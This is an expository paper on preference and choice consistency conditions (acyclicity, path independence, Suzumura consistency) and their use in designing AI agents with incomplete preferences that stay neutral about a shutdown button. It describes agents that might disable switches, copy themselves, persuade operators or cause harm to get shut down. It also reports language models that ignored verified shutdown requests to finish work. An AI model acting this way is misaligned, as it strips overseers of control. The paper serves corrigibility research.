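# Acyclicity and choice-consistency conditions for agents with incomplete preferences in the shutdown problem

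## Preferences, choices and the shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable artificial agent that people can still switch off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets out three requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, it should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue goals competently. One approach gives the agent incomplete preferences, which means that it ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. Theorists of social choice, the branch of economics that studies how to combine many people's rankings into one, have long asked whether such an agent is coherent, or even has a definite way of choosing. They worked out consistency conditions for preferences and for choices, which researchers on the shutdown problem have adopted.

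Any two of the three demands are easy to meet. An agent that does nothing meets the first two. An agent with a disconnected button can pursue its goals competently and has no reason to care who presses it. An agent with a working button and an ordinary goal will stop on command and do good work, but it may also keep people away from the button. Some systems meet all three demands easily. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that anyone could shut it down and could not interfere if it did. He worries about agents that do know and can interfere, by disabling the switch, copying themselves to another server or persuading the operators not to shut them down.

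Current language models mostly stop when told to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven recent models a way to check that each request was genuine. Non-compliance rates were 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recorded developer sessions. Some models confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, citing unfinished work.

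### The origin of the problem

The name and the two-sided second demand come from *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where three of the four authors worked, had announced the paper in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and shutdown is the crudest form of correction. They do not expect anyone to fit a shutdown button to a real system, but use it as a toy model simple enough to make the incentives visible.

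They set five requirements for the agent's utility function. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down when the shutdown button is pressed, no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. Any agents that the agent builds must obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, the agent should maximise the utility function its programmers wrote for normal operation. Thornley's three parts include all of these requirements except the one about agents that the agent builds.

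In the model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent sees which they did and acts again. It maximises expected utility, using one function for normal operation and another that rewards shutting down after a press. The difficulty is setting the value of shutdown relative to that of normal operation. As an illustration, if normal operation is worth 10, shutting down after a press is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50%, leaving the button alone is worth 7 on average. Another action lowers the value of normal operation by 1 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. It is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent takes it. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, leaving the button alone is worth 15, while an action that lowers the value of normal operation by 1 and raises the chance of a press to 90% is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. This agent tries to get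 the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do something deliberately harmful to make its programmers press it. The agent leaves the button alone only when the value of shutdown is at or near 10, and that balance is lost as soon as its prospects in normal operation change.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the four authors, had proposed a repair called utility indifference, which adds a correcting term, recalculated for each action, to keep the two branches equal in expected value. This removes the incentives just described, but the agent now evaluates each action as if nobody will press the button. That gives it a reason to have the button pressed when things turn out badly. Suppose that a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button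 stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. It also will not give up any value, however little, to make sure that machines it builds can shut down. Soares and colleagues conclude that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation altogether, and they do not know what would replace it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a press because he sees no reason to assume that an agent does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further and defend agents that aim at their own shutdown, arguing that such agents need not manipulate people into granting it. Thorstad's exception is reasonable for the catastrophic cases that concern him. But an agent that generally prefers to be shut down is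 the agent in the second calculation above, and anyone proposing that design has to explain why the agent will not misbehave to get shut down. Thornley keeps the ban, as do Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. With the ban in place, the agent should try neither to cause nor to prevent a press, and this requirement is what makes incomplete preferences look attractive.

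### Four relations and four trajectories

An agent that maximises a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them as equally good. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, observe that work on the preferences of people and artificial agents often assumes such complete rankings, and they review reasons for modelling preferences in other ways. Dropping the assumption requires separate terms for "equally good" and "not ranked".

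Thornley's agents have preferences over trajectories and over lotteries. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, with probabilities given by the agent's own beliefs about what will follow from an action. Thornley claims only that the agent acts as if it had beliefs and preferences, just as MuZero acts as if it wanted to checkmate its opponent. He links preference to behaviour by saying that if the agent strictly prefers one available action to another, it reliably does not choose the less preferred one.

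The basic relation is weak preference. Write x ≽ y when the agent regards x as at least as good as y. For any two options there are then two questions, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x, and the answers fix how the options stand:

- x ≽ y but not y ≽ x: the agent *strictly prefers* x to y, written x ≻ y (and the other way round for y ≻ x).
- Both x ≽ y and y ≽ x: the agent is *indifferent* between them, written x ~ y.
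- Neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x: the agent has a *preferential gap* between them.

An agent with no gaps has complete preferences. Thornley uses completeness, among other assumptions, to prove that useful agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, so completeness is a candidate for removal.

Thornley uses the example of an agent whose job is to discover facts. Four of its possible trajectories are s, s+, l and l+. In s, the agent shuts down early after discovering four facts. In s+, it shuts down at the same time as in s but discovers five. In l, it runs for longer than in s and discovers four, and in l+ it runs for exactly as long as in l and discovers five.

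| Pair | How the agent ranks it |
|---|---|
| s+ and s | s+ ≻ s |
| l+ and l | l+ ≻ l |
| s and l | gap |
| s and l+ | gap |
| s+ and l | gap |
| s+ and l+ | gap |

The first two rows make the agent useful, because without them nobody could rely on it to find five facts rather than four in a given time. The four gaps are there because of the shutdown button. Pressing or blocking the button exchanges a long trajectory for a short one or the reverse, and the agent prefers neither trajectory to the other.

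An agent cannot be indifferent between short and long trajectories in every case, so indifference is not a simpler way to get the same result. Suppose that s ~ l and that weak preference is transitive, so that x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. Since s+ ≽ s and s ≽ l, it follows that s+ ≽ l. If l ≽ s+ also held, then s ≽ l and l ≽ s+ would imply s ≽ s+, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for s+ over s. So s+ ≻ l, and the same reasoning gives l+ ≻ s. An agent that is indifferent between s and l therefore has a reason to want the button pressed when the alternatives are s+ and l, and a reason to want it unpressed when they are s and l+. Of the four pairs that match a short trajectory with a long one, at most two can be ties.

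The sweetening test is to improve one of two options slightly and see whether the agent now strictly prefers it. If the agent was indifferent, any improvement creates a strict preference, and any worsening creates one in the other direction. A single improvement that fails to produce a preference therefore rules out indifference. If the agent had a gap, the improvement may change nothing, though a large enough one could close some gaps. In the table, the agent has a gap between s and l, and the gap remains after s is improved to s+.

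Insensitivity to a small sweetening is enough to show a preferential gap if the agent's preferences are transitive. Benavoli and colleagues describe a decision-maker who has an ordinary utility scale but cannot tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some threshold. If the threshold is 1 and two options are each worth 3, she cannot tell them apart even after one is improved to 3.5, so an observer might conclude that she has a gap of the kind in the table. Further sweetening would reveal the difference. Once the improved option is worth 4.5, she chooses it every time, whereas the agent in the table does not start to prefer the short trajectory to the long one just because the short one has improved.

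### From preferences to choices

What an agent does depends on its rule for choosing as well as its preferences. A menu is the set of options available on an occasion (Thornley calls this an option set). A choice function C assigns to each menu A a set C(A) of options from A, any one of which the agent may choose.

One can derive a choice function from preferences, or preferences from a choice function. Benavoli and colleagues start from choices because those are what an observer sees, and they define x ≻ y to mean C({x, y}) = {x}. When C({x, y}) contains both options, the observer knows only that neither is strictly preferred to the other. An observer who finds that C({s, l}) = {s, l} could then run the sweetening test by offering the menu {s+, l}. A transitive agent that had been indifferent between s and l would have to choose s+, while the agent in the table may still choose either option.

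Gaps of this sort arise naturally when a decision-maker has more than one standard. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, one option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on two scales and another scores 9.47 and 3.05. Each is better on one scale, and there is no set rate for trading one scale against the other, so both remain eligible. A third option, which scores 7.25 and 1.79, is worse than both on each scale and is ruled out.

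The textbook rule is to choose a best option, but for an agent with incomplete preferences, "best" can mean two different things. An option x is greatest on a menu if the agent weakly prefers it to every option there, and maximal if there is no y on the menu with y ≻ x. Every greatest option is maximal. If preferences are complete, every maximal option is also greatest. When x is maximal, y ≻ x is false for every y on the menu, so either y ≽ x is false, in which case completeness implies x ≽ y, or y ≽ x and x ≽ y are both true. In both cases x ≽ y, so x is greatest. Economists who assume completeness can therefore use the two notions interchangeably.

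The menu {s+, l} has no greatest option. There is a gap between s+ and l, so neither s+ ≽ l nor l ≽ s+ holds, and a rule of choosing a greatest option selects nothing. An agent with gaps therefore needs a choice rule based on maximal options. Both s+ and l are maximal, because the agent strictly prefers neither to the other. If s is added to the menu, they are still the only maximal options, because the agent strictly prefers s+ to s. From all four trajectories, the maximal options are s+ and l+, so the agent rejects the inferior trajectory of each length and may choose either of the others. This is roughly the behaviour wanted in the shutdown problem, competence at any given length without a preference about the length.

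Such a rule still lets the agent choose l from {s+, l} and, on another occasion, s from {s, l}, so two permissible choices can take it from s+ to s, which it likes less. It also lets the agent take the longer trajectory every time, which would look to the operators very much like avoiding shutdown. And the rule works only if there are maximal options to choose. If the agent strictly preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, it would strictly prefer some other option to each one in {x, y, z}, and no choice would be permissible. Acyclicity rules this out by forbidding cycles made up wholly of strict preferences. Suzumura consistency is stricter and forbids any cycle of weak preferences that contains even one strict preference. Both are weaker than requiring preferences to be complete and transitive. Which conditions of this kind can an agent with the preferences in the table satisfy, and does satisfying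 them help keep it neutral about its shutdown button?

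## Consistency conditions on choice functions, from Arrow to 1976

Acyclicity and related conditions entered economics through the study of group choice. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that combine everyone's rankings of the options into one social ranking. He required the social ranking to be complete and transitive, and he required the rule to work whatever rankings people hold, to put x above y whenever everyone does, and to rank x against y using only how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which society strictly prefers whatever one particular person strictly prefers.

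Majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, retell Howard Raiffa's story of a Mr Jones who prefers property A to B, B to C and C to A. He might form these preferences by comparing each pair on cost, space and location and favouring the property that is better on two of the three.

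### Weaker demands than transitivity

Many social choice theorists thought it excessive to require transitivity of a group's preferences. A committee needs to be able to choose, but it is less clear that it needs a ranking in which indifference is transitive, as equality between numbers is.

Amartya Sen introduced quasi-transitivity in 1969 to find out what would happen to Arrow's theorem if social preference did not have to be fully transitive. A relation is quasi-transitive if x ≻ y and y ≻ z imply x ≻ z. Indifference need not be transitive. This weaker condition permits a unanimity rule, under which society strictly prefers x to y when all the voters do, and treats every pair on which they disagree as a tie. Suppose one voter ranks x above y above z and another ranks z above x above y. They agree only that x is better than y, so the social preference is x ≻ y, y ~ z and z ~ x. This relation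 is complete and quasi-transitive, but it is not transitive, because y ≽ z and z ≽ x hold while y ≽ x does not.

Neither voter is a dictator here, but each has a veto, since society never strictly prefers an option over one voter's objection. Some ways of weakening transitivity, however, are too slight to avoid dictatorship. Benavoli and colleagues' decision-maker, who notices a difference in value only above a fixed threshold, has preferences that economists call a semiorder. Her indifference is not transitive, because differences too small to notice can add up to one that she notices. Blair and Pollak showed in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that Arrow's result still holds if the social preference only has to be a semiorder.

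Acyclicity is weaker than quasi-transitivity. A relation is acyclic if x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ never occurs together with xₙ ≻ x₁. Every quasi-transitive relation is acyclic, because the chain would give x₁ ≻ xₙ and so exclude xₙ ≻ x₁. The converse fails, and *Acyclic Rational Choice with Indifference-Transitivity* (Kamo and Nagahisa, 2017) gives an example from a city council election. A voter favours Party X, to which candidates a and c belong. Candidate b belongs to Party Y but is an old friend. The voter admires a enough to prefer a to b, and prefers b to c, who is a stranger. Between a and c, the voter considers only party and is indifferent. So a ≻ b, b ≻ c and a ~ c, which is acyclic but not quasi-transitive because the voter does not strictly prefer a to c.

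In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) kept Arrow's other conditions but required only that the social preference be acyclic. They found that if there are more options than people, someone must be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions, which depends on the number of options and people. Kamo and Nagahisa report, from earlier work with Iritani, that if indifference must also be transitive and there are four or more options, exactly one person has a general veto.

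The part of this research that applies to designing a single agent is about how an agent behaves if its preferences are acyclic or quasi-transitive but not transitive. The results on vetoes matter little here because there are no voters to satisfy.

### Five conditions on choices

Bossert and Suzumura trace the modern practice of inferring preferences from choices to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who buys x when y is affordable never buys y on another occasion when x is affordable. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea in 1950 from pairs of purchases to chains of purchases. In 1959 Arrow dropped the consumer setting and allowed a menu to be any finite set of options, which made the theory much simpler.

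His setting is the one used here. There are finitely many options, any non-empty set of them can be a menu, and the choice function C returns at least one option from each menu. He also assumes that, for the agent, every option is at least as good as itself.

| Condition | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| α (contraction) | If x ∈ A ⊆ B and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A) | An option that the agent may choose from a large menu stays choosable when other options disappear |
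| β | If A ⊆ B and x, y ∈ C(A), then x ∈ C(B) exactly when y ∈ C(B) | If the agent may choose either of two options from a small menu, then on any larger menu it may choose both or neither |
| γ (expansion) | If x ∈ C(A) and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A∪B) | An option that the agent may choose from each of two menus is choosable when they are merged |
| Aizerman condition | If C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B, then C(A) ⊆ C(B) | Deleting options that the agent would not have chosen makes nothing new choosable |
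| Path independence | C(A∪B) = C(C(A)∪C(B)) | The agent can split a menu, choose from the parts, and then choose among the winners, with the same result as choosing from the whole menu |

Sen named the conditions α, β and γ, although α is older and is also called Chernoff's axiom. He explained α and β with sporting champions. Under α, a world champion from Pakistan must also be a champion of Pakistan. Under β, if Pakistan has two joint champions and one of them is a world champion, the other must be a world champion too. β is a much stronger claim. It holds if being joint champions means being equally good, but it can fail if it means only that neither managed to beat the other, because a foreign player might well beat one of them and not the other.

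The voter in the council election violates the Aizerman condition. From {a, b, c} the voter chooses only a, because a ≻ b and b ≻ c rule out b and c. Removing b, whom the voter did not choose, makes c as acceptable as a.

Plott (1973) introduced path independence in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*. Arrow had defended transitivity by arguing that it makes the final choice independent of the path to it. Plott made that independence a separate condition, which requires less than transitivity. The council voter's choices violate path independence. If the voter compares a with b and then the winner with c, the final comparison is between a and c and either may win, but only a can win when the voter chooses from the whole menu. Anyone who controls the order of the comparisons can therefore give c a chance of being chosen.

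Path independence is equivalent to α and the Aizerman condition together. Suppose first that C is path independent, and that x ∈ C(B) and x ∈ A ⊆ B. If we split B into A and the rest, path independence implies that anything the agent may choose from B, it may also choose from the part containing it. So x ∈ C(A), as α requires. For the Aizerman condition, suppose that C(B) ⊆ A ⊆ B. By α, C(B) ⊆ C(A), so C(A)∪C(B) = C(A). Path independence then implies C(B) = C(C(A)), and applied to A alone it implies C(C(A)) = C(A). Hence C(A) = C(B). Conversely, suppose that C satisfies α and the Aizerman condition. By α, C(A∪B) ⊆ C(A)∪C(B). Applying α again gives C(A∪B) ⊆ C(C(A)∪C(B)), and the Aizerman condition gives the reverse inclusion.

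### Which relation lies behind the choices

Three combinations of conditions each correspond to a kind of preference relation. A choice function satisfies the conditions on the left if and only if it always selects the greatest options according to some relation of the kind on the right.

| Conditions on choices | Preference relation |
|---|---|
| α and γ | complete and acyclic |
| path independence and γ | complete and quasi-transitive |
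| α and β | complete and transitive |

One direction of the proof for the acyclic case starts from a complete, acyclic relation ≽ and an agent that chooses the greatest options. Every finite menu has a greatest option. If one had none, then by completeness each option would have another on the menu strictly preferred to it, and moving repeatedly from an option to a better one would eventually lead back to an option already visited, completing a strict cycle. Condition α holds because an option at least as good as everything on a menu is at least as good as everything on any part of it. Condition γ holds because an option at least as good as everything in A and everything in B is at least as good as everything in A∪B.

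For the other direction, we start from a choice function that satisfies α and γ and have to find the relation. We define the preferences from choices between pairs, with x ≽ y meaning that x ∈ C({x, y}).

1. *The relation is complete.* C always returns something, so x or y (or both) must be in C({x, y}).
2. *The agent chooses only greatest options.* Suppose that x ∈ C(S), and let y be any other option in S. By α, x ∈ C({x, y}), so x ≽ y. Since y could be anything in S, x is greatest.
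3. *The agent may choose every greatest option.* Suppose that x ≽ y for every y in S. Then x is choosable from each of the pairs {x, y}. Merging these pairs one after another produces S, and by γ the agent may still choose x after each merger.
4. *The relation is acyclic.* Suppose that x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₙ ≻ x₁. On the menu {x₁, …, xₙ}, every option has another strictly preferred to it, so none is greatest. By step 2 the agent could choose nothing from this menu, but C always returns something. So there is no such cycle.

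Kamo and Nagahisa point out that steps 2 and 4 use only α. An agent that chooses something from every menu and satisfies α therefore never has a strict cycle in its pairwise choices. If its choices also satisfy γ, the pairwise choices determine all the others. Only one complete relation can generate these choices, because it has to match what the agent chooses from every pair.

For the quasi-transitive case, path independence implies α, so the steps above give a complete, acyclic relation. Suppose that x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and split {x, y, z} in two ways. If we split off x, the agent chooses y from {y, z} and then x from {x, y}. If we split off z, it chooses x from {x, y} and then faces {x, z}. Both paths must lead to the same result, so it chooses only x from {x, z}, which means that x ≻ z. Conversely, suppose that an agent has complete, quasi-transitive preferences and chooses the greatest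 options. It satisfies α, as before. If it rejects x from a menu, some option there is strictly preferred to x. Moving up from that option to better ones ends at an option the agent may choose, which is also strictly preferred to x because strict preference is transitive. Deleting other rejected options leaves this option on the menu, so x is still rejected, as the Aizerman condition requires.

Conditions α and β also imply that weak preference is transitive. Suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If the agent may choose z from {x, y, z}, then by α it may choose z from {y, z}. It may also choose y from {y, z}, so by β it may choose y from {x, y, z}. If it may choose y from {x, y, z}, the same argument applied to {x, y} shows that it may choose x. Since the agent may choose something from {x, y, z}, it may in every case choose x, and x ≽ z follows by α. Conditions α and β also imply γ. Suppose that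 x is in both C(A) and C(B), and let w be any option in C(A∪B). Then w belongs to A or to B, and by α the agent may choose w from that set. It may also choose x from that set, so by β it may choose x from A∪B.

Arrow proved the transitive case in 1959 using the weak axiom, which is equivalent to α and β together when every menu is available. Sen also treated this case in 1971, and gave the acyclic case in terms of α and γ. Kamo and Nagahisa credit the acyclic case to *Impossibility theorems without collective rationality* (Blair, Bordes and colleagues, 1976). In place of γ, that paper used Plott's condition that if x is choosable against each option on a menu separately, it is choosable from the menu. Given α, this condition is equivalent to γ. The paper also introduced a "superset axiom" that, given α, is equivalent to the Aizerman condition, named after later work by Mark Aizerman. Bossert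 and Suzumura cite work on weaker kinds of rationality in this setting by Plott, Blair and colleagues, Georges Bordes and Thomas Schwartz, all published between 1973 and 1976.

These theorems did not resolve social choice theory's difficulty. In *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) still call it highly problematic to require that a group's choices come from a preference relation, and they suggest using relations between sets of options instead.

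The theorems assume that every menu is available, so they may not apply to an agent whose recorded choices cover only some menus. Suppose that an observer has offered only pairs, and that the agent took x over y, y over z and z over x. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, and α and γ exclude nothing, since the observer never offered all three options together. Yet the pairwise preferences form a cycle. Bossert and Suzumura stress that conditions which are equivalent when every menu is available are no longer equivalent when some are missing. The observer need not offer every menu, however. Sen showed in 1971 that if the weak axiom holds on all menus of two and three options, chains of choices cannot conflict either. With four trajectories, the observer would need to offer six pairs and four triples.

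### The agent with gaps

Among s, s+ and l, the only strict preference of Thornley's fact-finding agent is s+ ≻ s. The agent chooses maximal options because its preferential gaps leave some menus without a greatest option.

By comparison, an agent with no gaps could also have s+ ≻ s but be indifferent between l and each short trajectory (s ~ l and l ~ s+). Its preferences would be complete but not transitive.

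| Menu | Agent with gaps: greatest | Agent with gaps: maximal | Agent with ties: greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| {s} | s | s | s |
| {s+} | s+ | s+ | s+ |
| {l} | l | l | l |
| {s, s+} | s+ | s+ | s+ |
| {s, l} | none | s, l | s, l |
| {s+, l} | none | s+, l | s+, l |
| {s, s+, l} | none | s+, l | s+, l |

The maximal choices satisfy α. The agent may choose s+ and l from the full menu, and it may choose each from every smaller menu that contains it. The maximal choices also satisfy γ. The agent may choose l from {s, l}, from {s+, l}, and from their union. Likewise, it may choose s+ from {s, s+}, from {s+, l}, and from their union. The trajectory s gives no counterexample to γ, since the agent never chooses it when s+ is available.

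We can check path independence by splitting the full menu in two in each of the three possible ways. If the agent first chooses from {s, s+}, it keeps s+, and it may then choose either trajectory from {s+, l}. If it first chooses from {s, l}, it may keep both, and adding s+ restores the full menu, from which it may choose s+ or l. If it first chooses from {s+, l}, it may again keep both, and after s is added it may still choose only s+ or l. The result is the same when the parts overlap. For example, the agent keeps s+ from {s, s+} and may keep both s and l from {s, l}, so it chooses from the full menu again.

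Condition β fails because the agent may choose either s or l from {s, l}, but once s+ is added, it may still choose l but not s. Thornley wants this behaviour. Adding s+ gives the agent a reason to drop s, because s+ is better and equally long, but no reason to drop l. An agent that satisfied β would have to drop both or neither. If it dropped both, only s+ would remain, so adding a slightly better short trajectory would make the agent choose early shutdown. If it dropped neither, it would be willing to choose s even though s+ was available.

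The theorem for α and β implies that no complete and transitive relation yields these choices. An observer can therefore infer that the agent's preferences are incomplete or intransitive, but can't tell which, because the agent with ties has no gaps and makes the same choices from every menu.

The same result holds for any acyclic relation ≽, however many trajectories it covers and however many gaps it has. We can define a new relation ≽* such that x ≽* y holds exactly when y ≻ x does not. The new relation is complete, because x ≻ y and y ≻ x can never both hold. It keeps all the strict preferences of the old relation, adds none, and turns every gap into a tie. Acyclicity and quasi-transitivity restrict only strict preferences, so the new relation has whichever of these properties the old one has. An option is greatest under ≽* when nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it, which is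 also what makes it maximal under ≽. An agent that chooses maximal options under ≽ therefore has the same choice function as one that chooses greatest options under ≽*, so no condition on choice functions, including the five above, can distinguish the two agents.

The sweetening test does not help either, because the agent with ties has intransitive preferences. It prefers s+ to s, but is indifferent between s and l and between s+ and l.

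More menus can exclude one version of the rival explanation, that the agent puts every trajectory on a single scale and ignores small differences. With only three trajectories, this explanation can fit the agent's choices. For example, a threshold of 1 and values of 0 for s, 0.75 for l and 1.5 for s+ reproduce every choice in the table. Adding l+ makes such a fit impossible for any threshold t. The agent refuses s when s+ is available, so the value of s+ must exceed that of s by more than t. Similarly, l+ must exceed l by more than t, so these two differences add up to more than 2t. But their sum also equals the amount by which s+ exceeds l plus the amount by which l+ exceeds s. The agent has no strict preference in either of those mixed pairs, so each amount is at most t and the sum is at most 2t. An agent that chooses from all four trajectories in Thornley's pattern is therefore not just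 ignoring small differences in value. It could still have exact ties between every short trajectory and every long one, though such ties are harder to explain than a limit on perception.

The choices also fit a third description. Lahiri (2002), in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura’s Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*, proves that the strict part of any quasi-transitive relation consists of the preferences shared by every ranking in some set of rankings without ties. For s, s+ and l, two rankings are enough: one with s+ above s above l, and one with l above s+ above s. These are the rankings of the two voters in the unanimity rule. Sen's rule recorded the voters' disagreements as ties, but recording them as gaps in the preference relation would not change what the committee may choose.

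In a single choice, which description is right makes no difference to the operators, because all three agents refuse s when s+ is available and may choose either length. A claim that an agent has gaps therefore needs an assumption beyond its choice function, usually that its weak preferences are transitive. Under that assumption, a violation of β shows that the agent has gaps, since an agent with complete and transitive preferences satisfies β. Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok's 2006 axiom for incomplete preferences relies on the same assumption.

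Suzumura consistency is weaker than full transitivity but still rules out the agent with ties, because it forbids the cycle s ≽ l, l ≽ s+, s+ ≻ s in that agent's preferences. The agent with gaps has no such cycle.

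## Suzumura's consistency condition and the extension theorem, 1976 to 2010

The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced the condition in 1976 as "consistency". Other writers use that word for unrelated properties, so Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, call it Suzumura consistency. A relation is Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences x₀ ≽ x₁ ≽ … ≽ xₖ occurs together with xₖ ≻ x₀.

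Thornley's fact-finding agent still satisfies the condition when l+ is included. Its only weak preferences between different trajectories are s+ ≽ s and l+ ≽ l, so no chain of them returns to where it began. The agent with ties violates the condition through the loop s+ ≻ s ~ l ~ s+.

Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, call completeness a "richness" condition because it requires the agent to have a preference about every pair. They call transitivity, quasi-transitivity, acyclicity and Suzumura consistency "coherence" conditions, which require or forbid certain preferences when the agent has certain others. On this division, gaps make an agent's preferences less rich but don't determine whether they are coherent.

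### Its place among the other conditions

Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, because a transitive agent with x₀ ≽ … ≽ xₖ also has x₀ ≽ xₖ, which excludes xₖ ≻ x₀. Suzumura consistency implies acyclicity, because it rules out every loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one, including loops in which every preference is strict. Neither implication holds in reverse. Quasi-transitivity neither implies Suzumura consistency nor follows from it.

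| Preferences | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Suzumura consistent | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s+ ≻ s, gaps between l and both (agent with gaps) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, gap between x and z | no | no | yes | yes |
| s+ ≻ s, s ~ l, l ~ s+ (agent with ties) | no | yes | no | yes |
| a ≻ b, b ≻ c, a ~ c (the council voter) | no | no | no | yes |
| x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x | no | no | no | no |

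A committee can prefer x to y and y to z while leaving x and z unranked. Bossert and Suzumura (2006), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, give an example with four members. The committee ranks one option at least as high as another if nobody objects, or if three members prefer it and one objects. Otherwise it leaves the pair unranked. Two members rank x above y above z, one ranks z above x above y, and one ranks y above z above x. The committee then prefers x to y and y to z, each by three votes to one, but it splits two against two on x and z and so leaves them unranked.

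With three options, this rule can never produce a forbidden loop. If nobody objected to any preference in the loop, every member would be indifferent among all the options in it, and the committee would have no strict preference. So at least one preference in the loop passed by three votes to one. All four members then have strict views about that pair, and because no member's own ranking contains a loop, each of them must object to at least one preference in it. But a loop among three options has at most three preferences, each with at most one objector, so at most three members can object. Bossert and Suzumura show that, in general, ruling out forbidden loops among m options requires the objectors to make up less than 1/m of the members who are not indifferent. When there are at least as many options as members, a preference can therefore pass only if nobody objects.

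The table contains no complete relation that is Suzumura consistent but not transitive, because none can exist. Suppose a relation is complete and Suzumura consistent, every option is at least as good as itself, and x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Suzumura consistency rules out z ≻ x. If x ≽ z were false, completeness would imply z ≽ x, and hence z ≻ x, so x ≽ z must be true. Economists who assume completeness therefore have no use for the condition, which is probably one reason it attracted little attention for thirty years. Later work applied it to both individual and collective decisions, and Bossert (2018) surveys some of these applications in *Suzumura-consistent relations*.

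### The extension theorem

Suzumura introduced the condition mainly for a theorem about extending incomplete relations. One relation extends another if it keeps all its weak and strict preferences. An extension may rank previously unranked options, but it may not turn a strict preference into a tie or a tie into a strict preference. Suzumura proved that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it is Suzumura consistent.

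One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose that x₀ ≽ … ≽ xₖ and xₖ ≻ x₀. Any extension keeps these preferences, so a transitive one would also have x₀ ≽ xₖ, which contradicts xₖ ≻ x₀.

For the other direction, Lahiri gives a simple proof for finite sets, which sorts the options into layers.

1. *Join up the chains.* Write x ≽′ y when x and y are the same option or a chain of weak preferences leads from x to y. This new relation is transitive.
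2. *Check the strict preferences.* If x ≻ y, then x ≽′ y. If y ≽′ x held as well, a chain would lead from y to x, and together with x ≻ y it would make a forbidden loop. So x ≻′ y.
3. *Sort the options.* Put the maximal options under ≽′ in the top layer and remove them. Put the maximal options among the rest in the next layer, and continue until nothing remains. A finite set always has a maximal option under an acyclic relation, so no layer is empty.
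4. *Rank by layer.* If x ≻′ y, then y is not maximal while x remains, so x is in a higher layer. If x ~′ y, any option strictly better than one of them is strictly better than the other, so they are in the same layer. Ranking options by layer therefore keeps every preference, and it is complete and transitive.

Numbering the layers from the bottom up gives a utility function. So for finitely many options, an agent is Suzumura consistent exactly when some utility function agrees with all its preferences.

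For s, s+ and l, the top layer contains s+ and l, and the bottom layer contains s. This ordering is one of five possible completions.

| Completion | Between s and l | Between s+ and l |
|---|---|---|
| l ≻ s+ ≻ s | prefers l | prefers l |
| l ~ s+ ≻ s | prefers l | tie |
| s+ ≻ l ≻ s | prefers l | prefers s+ |
| s+ ≻ l ~ s | tie | prefers s+ |
| s+ ≻ s ≻ l | prefers s | prefers s+ |

Every completion contains a strict preference between a short trajectory and a long one, so an agent with that completion would, in some situation, have a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed. Adding l+ raises the number of completions to thirteen, but the difficulty remains. The theorem offers some reassurance to a designer who wants an agent with gaps, since a utility maximiser could share all of the agent's preferences, but it is not a reason to turn the agent into a utility maximiser. The agent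 also doesn't have to choose as any one of these maximisers would. It may choose l from {s+, l} and s from {s, l}, though none of the original five completions allows both choices.

Edward Szpilrajn proved the first theorem of this kind in 1930, for transitive strict preferences. Arrow stated a version for weak preferences in 1951, and Bengt Hansson published a full proof in 1968. Both results assume transitivity, but Suzumura's weaker condition is both necessary and sufficient for an extension. Quasi-transitivity is neither. The agent with ties has quasi-transitive preferences with no extension, and the committee's preferences have an extension but are not quasi-transitive.

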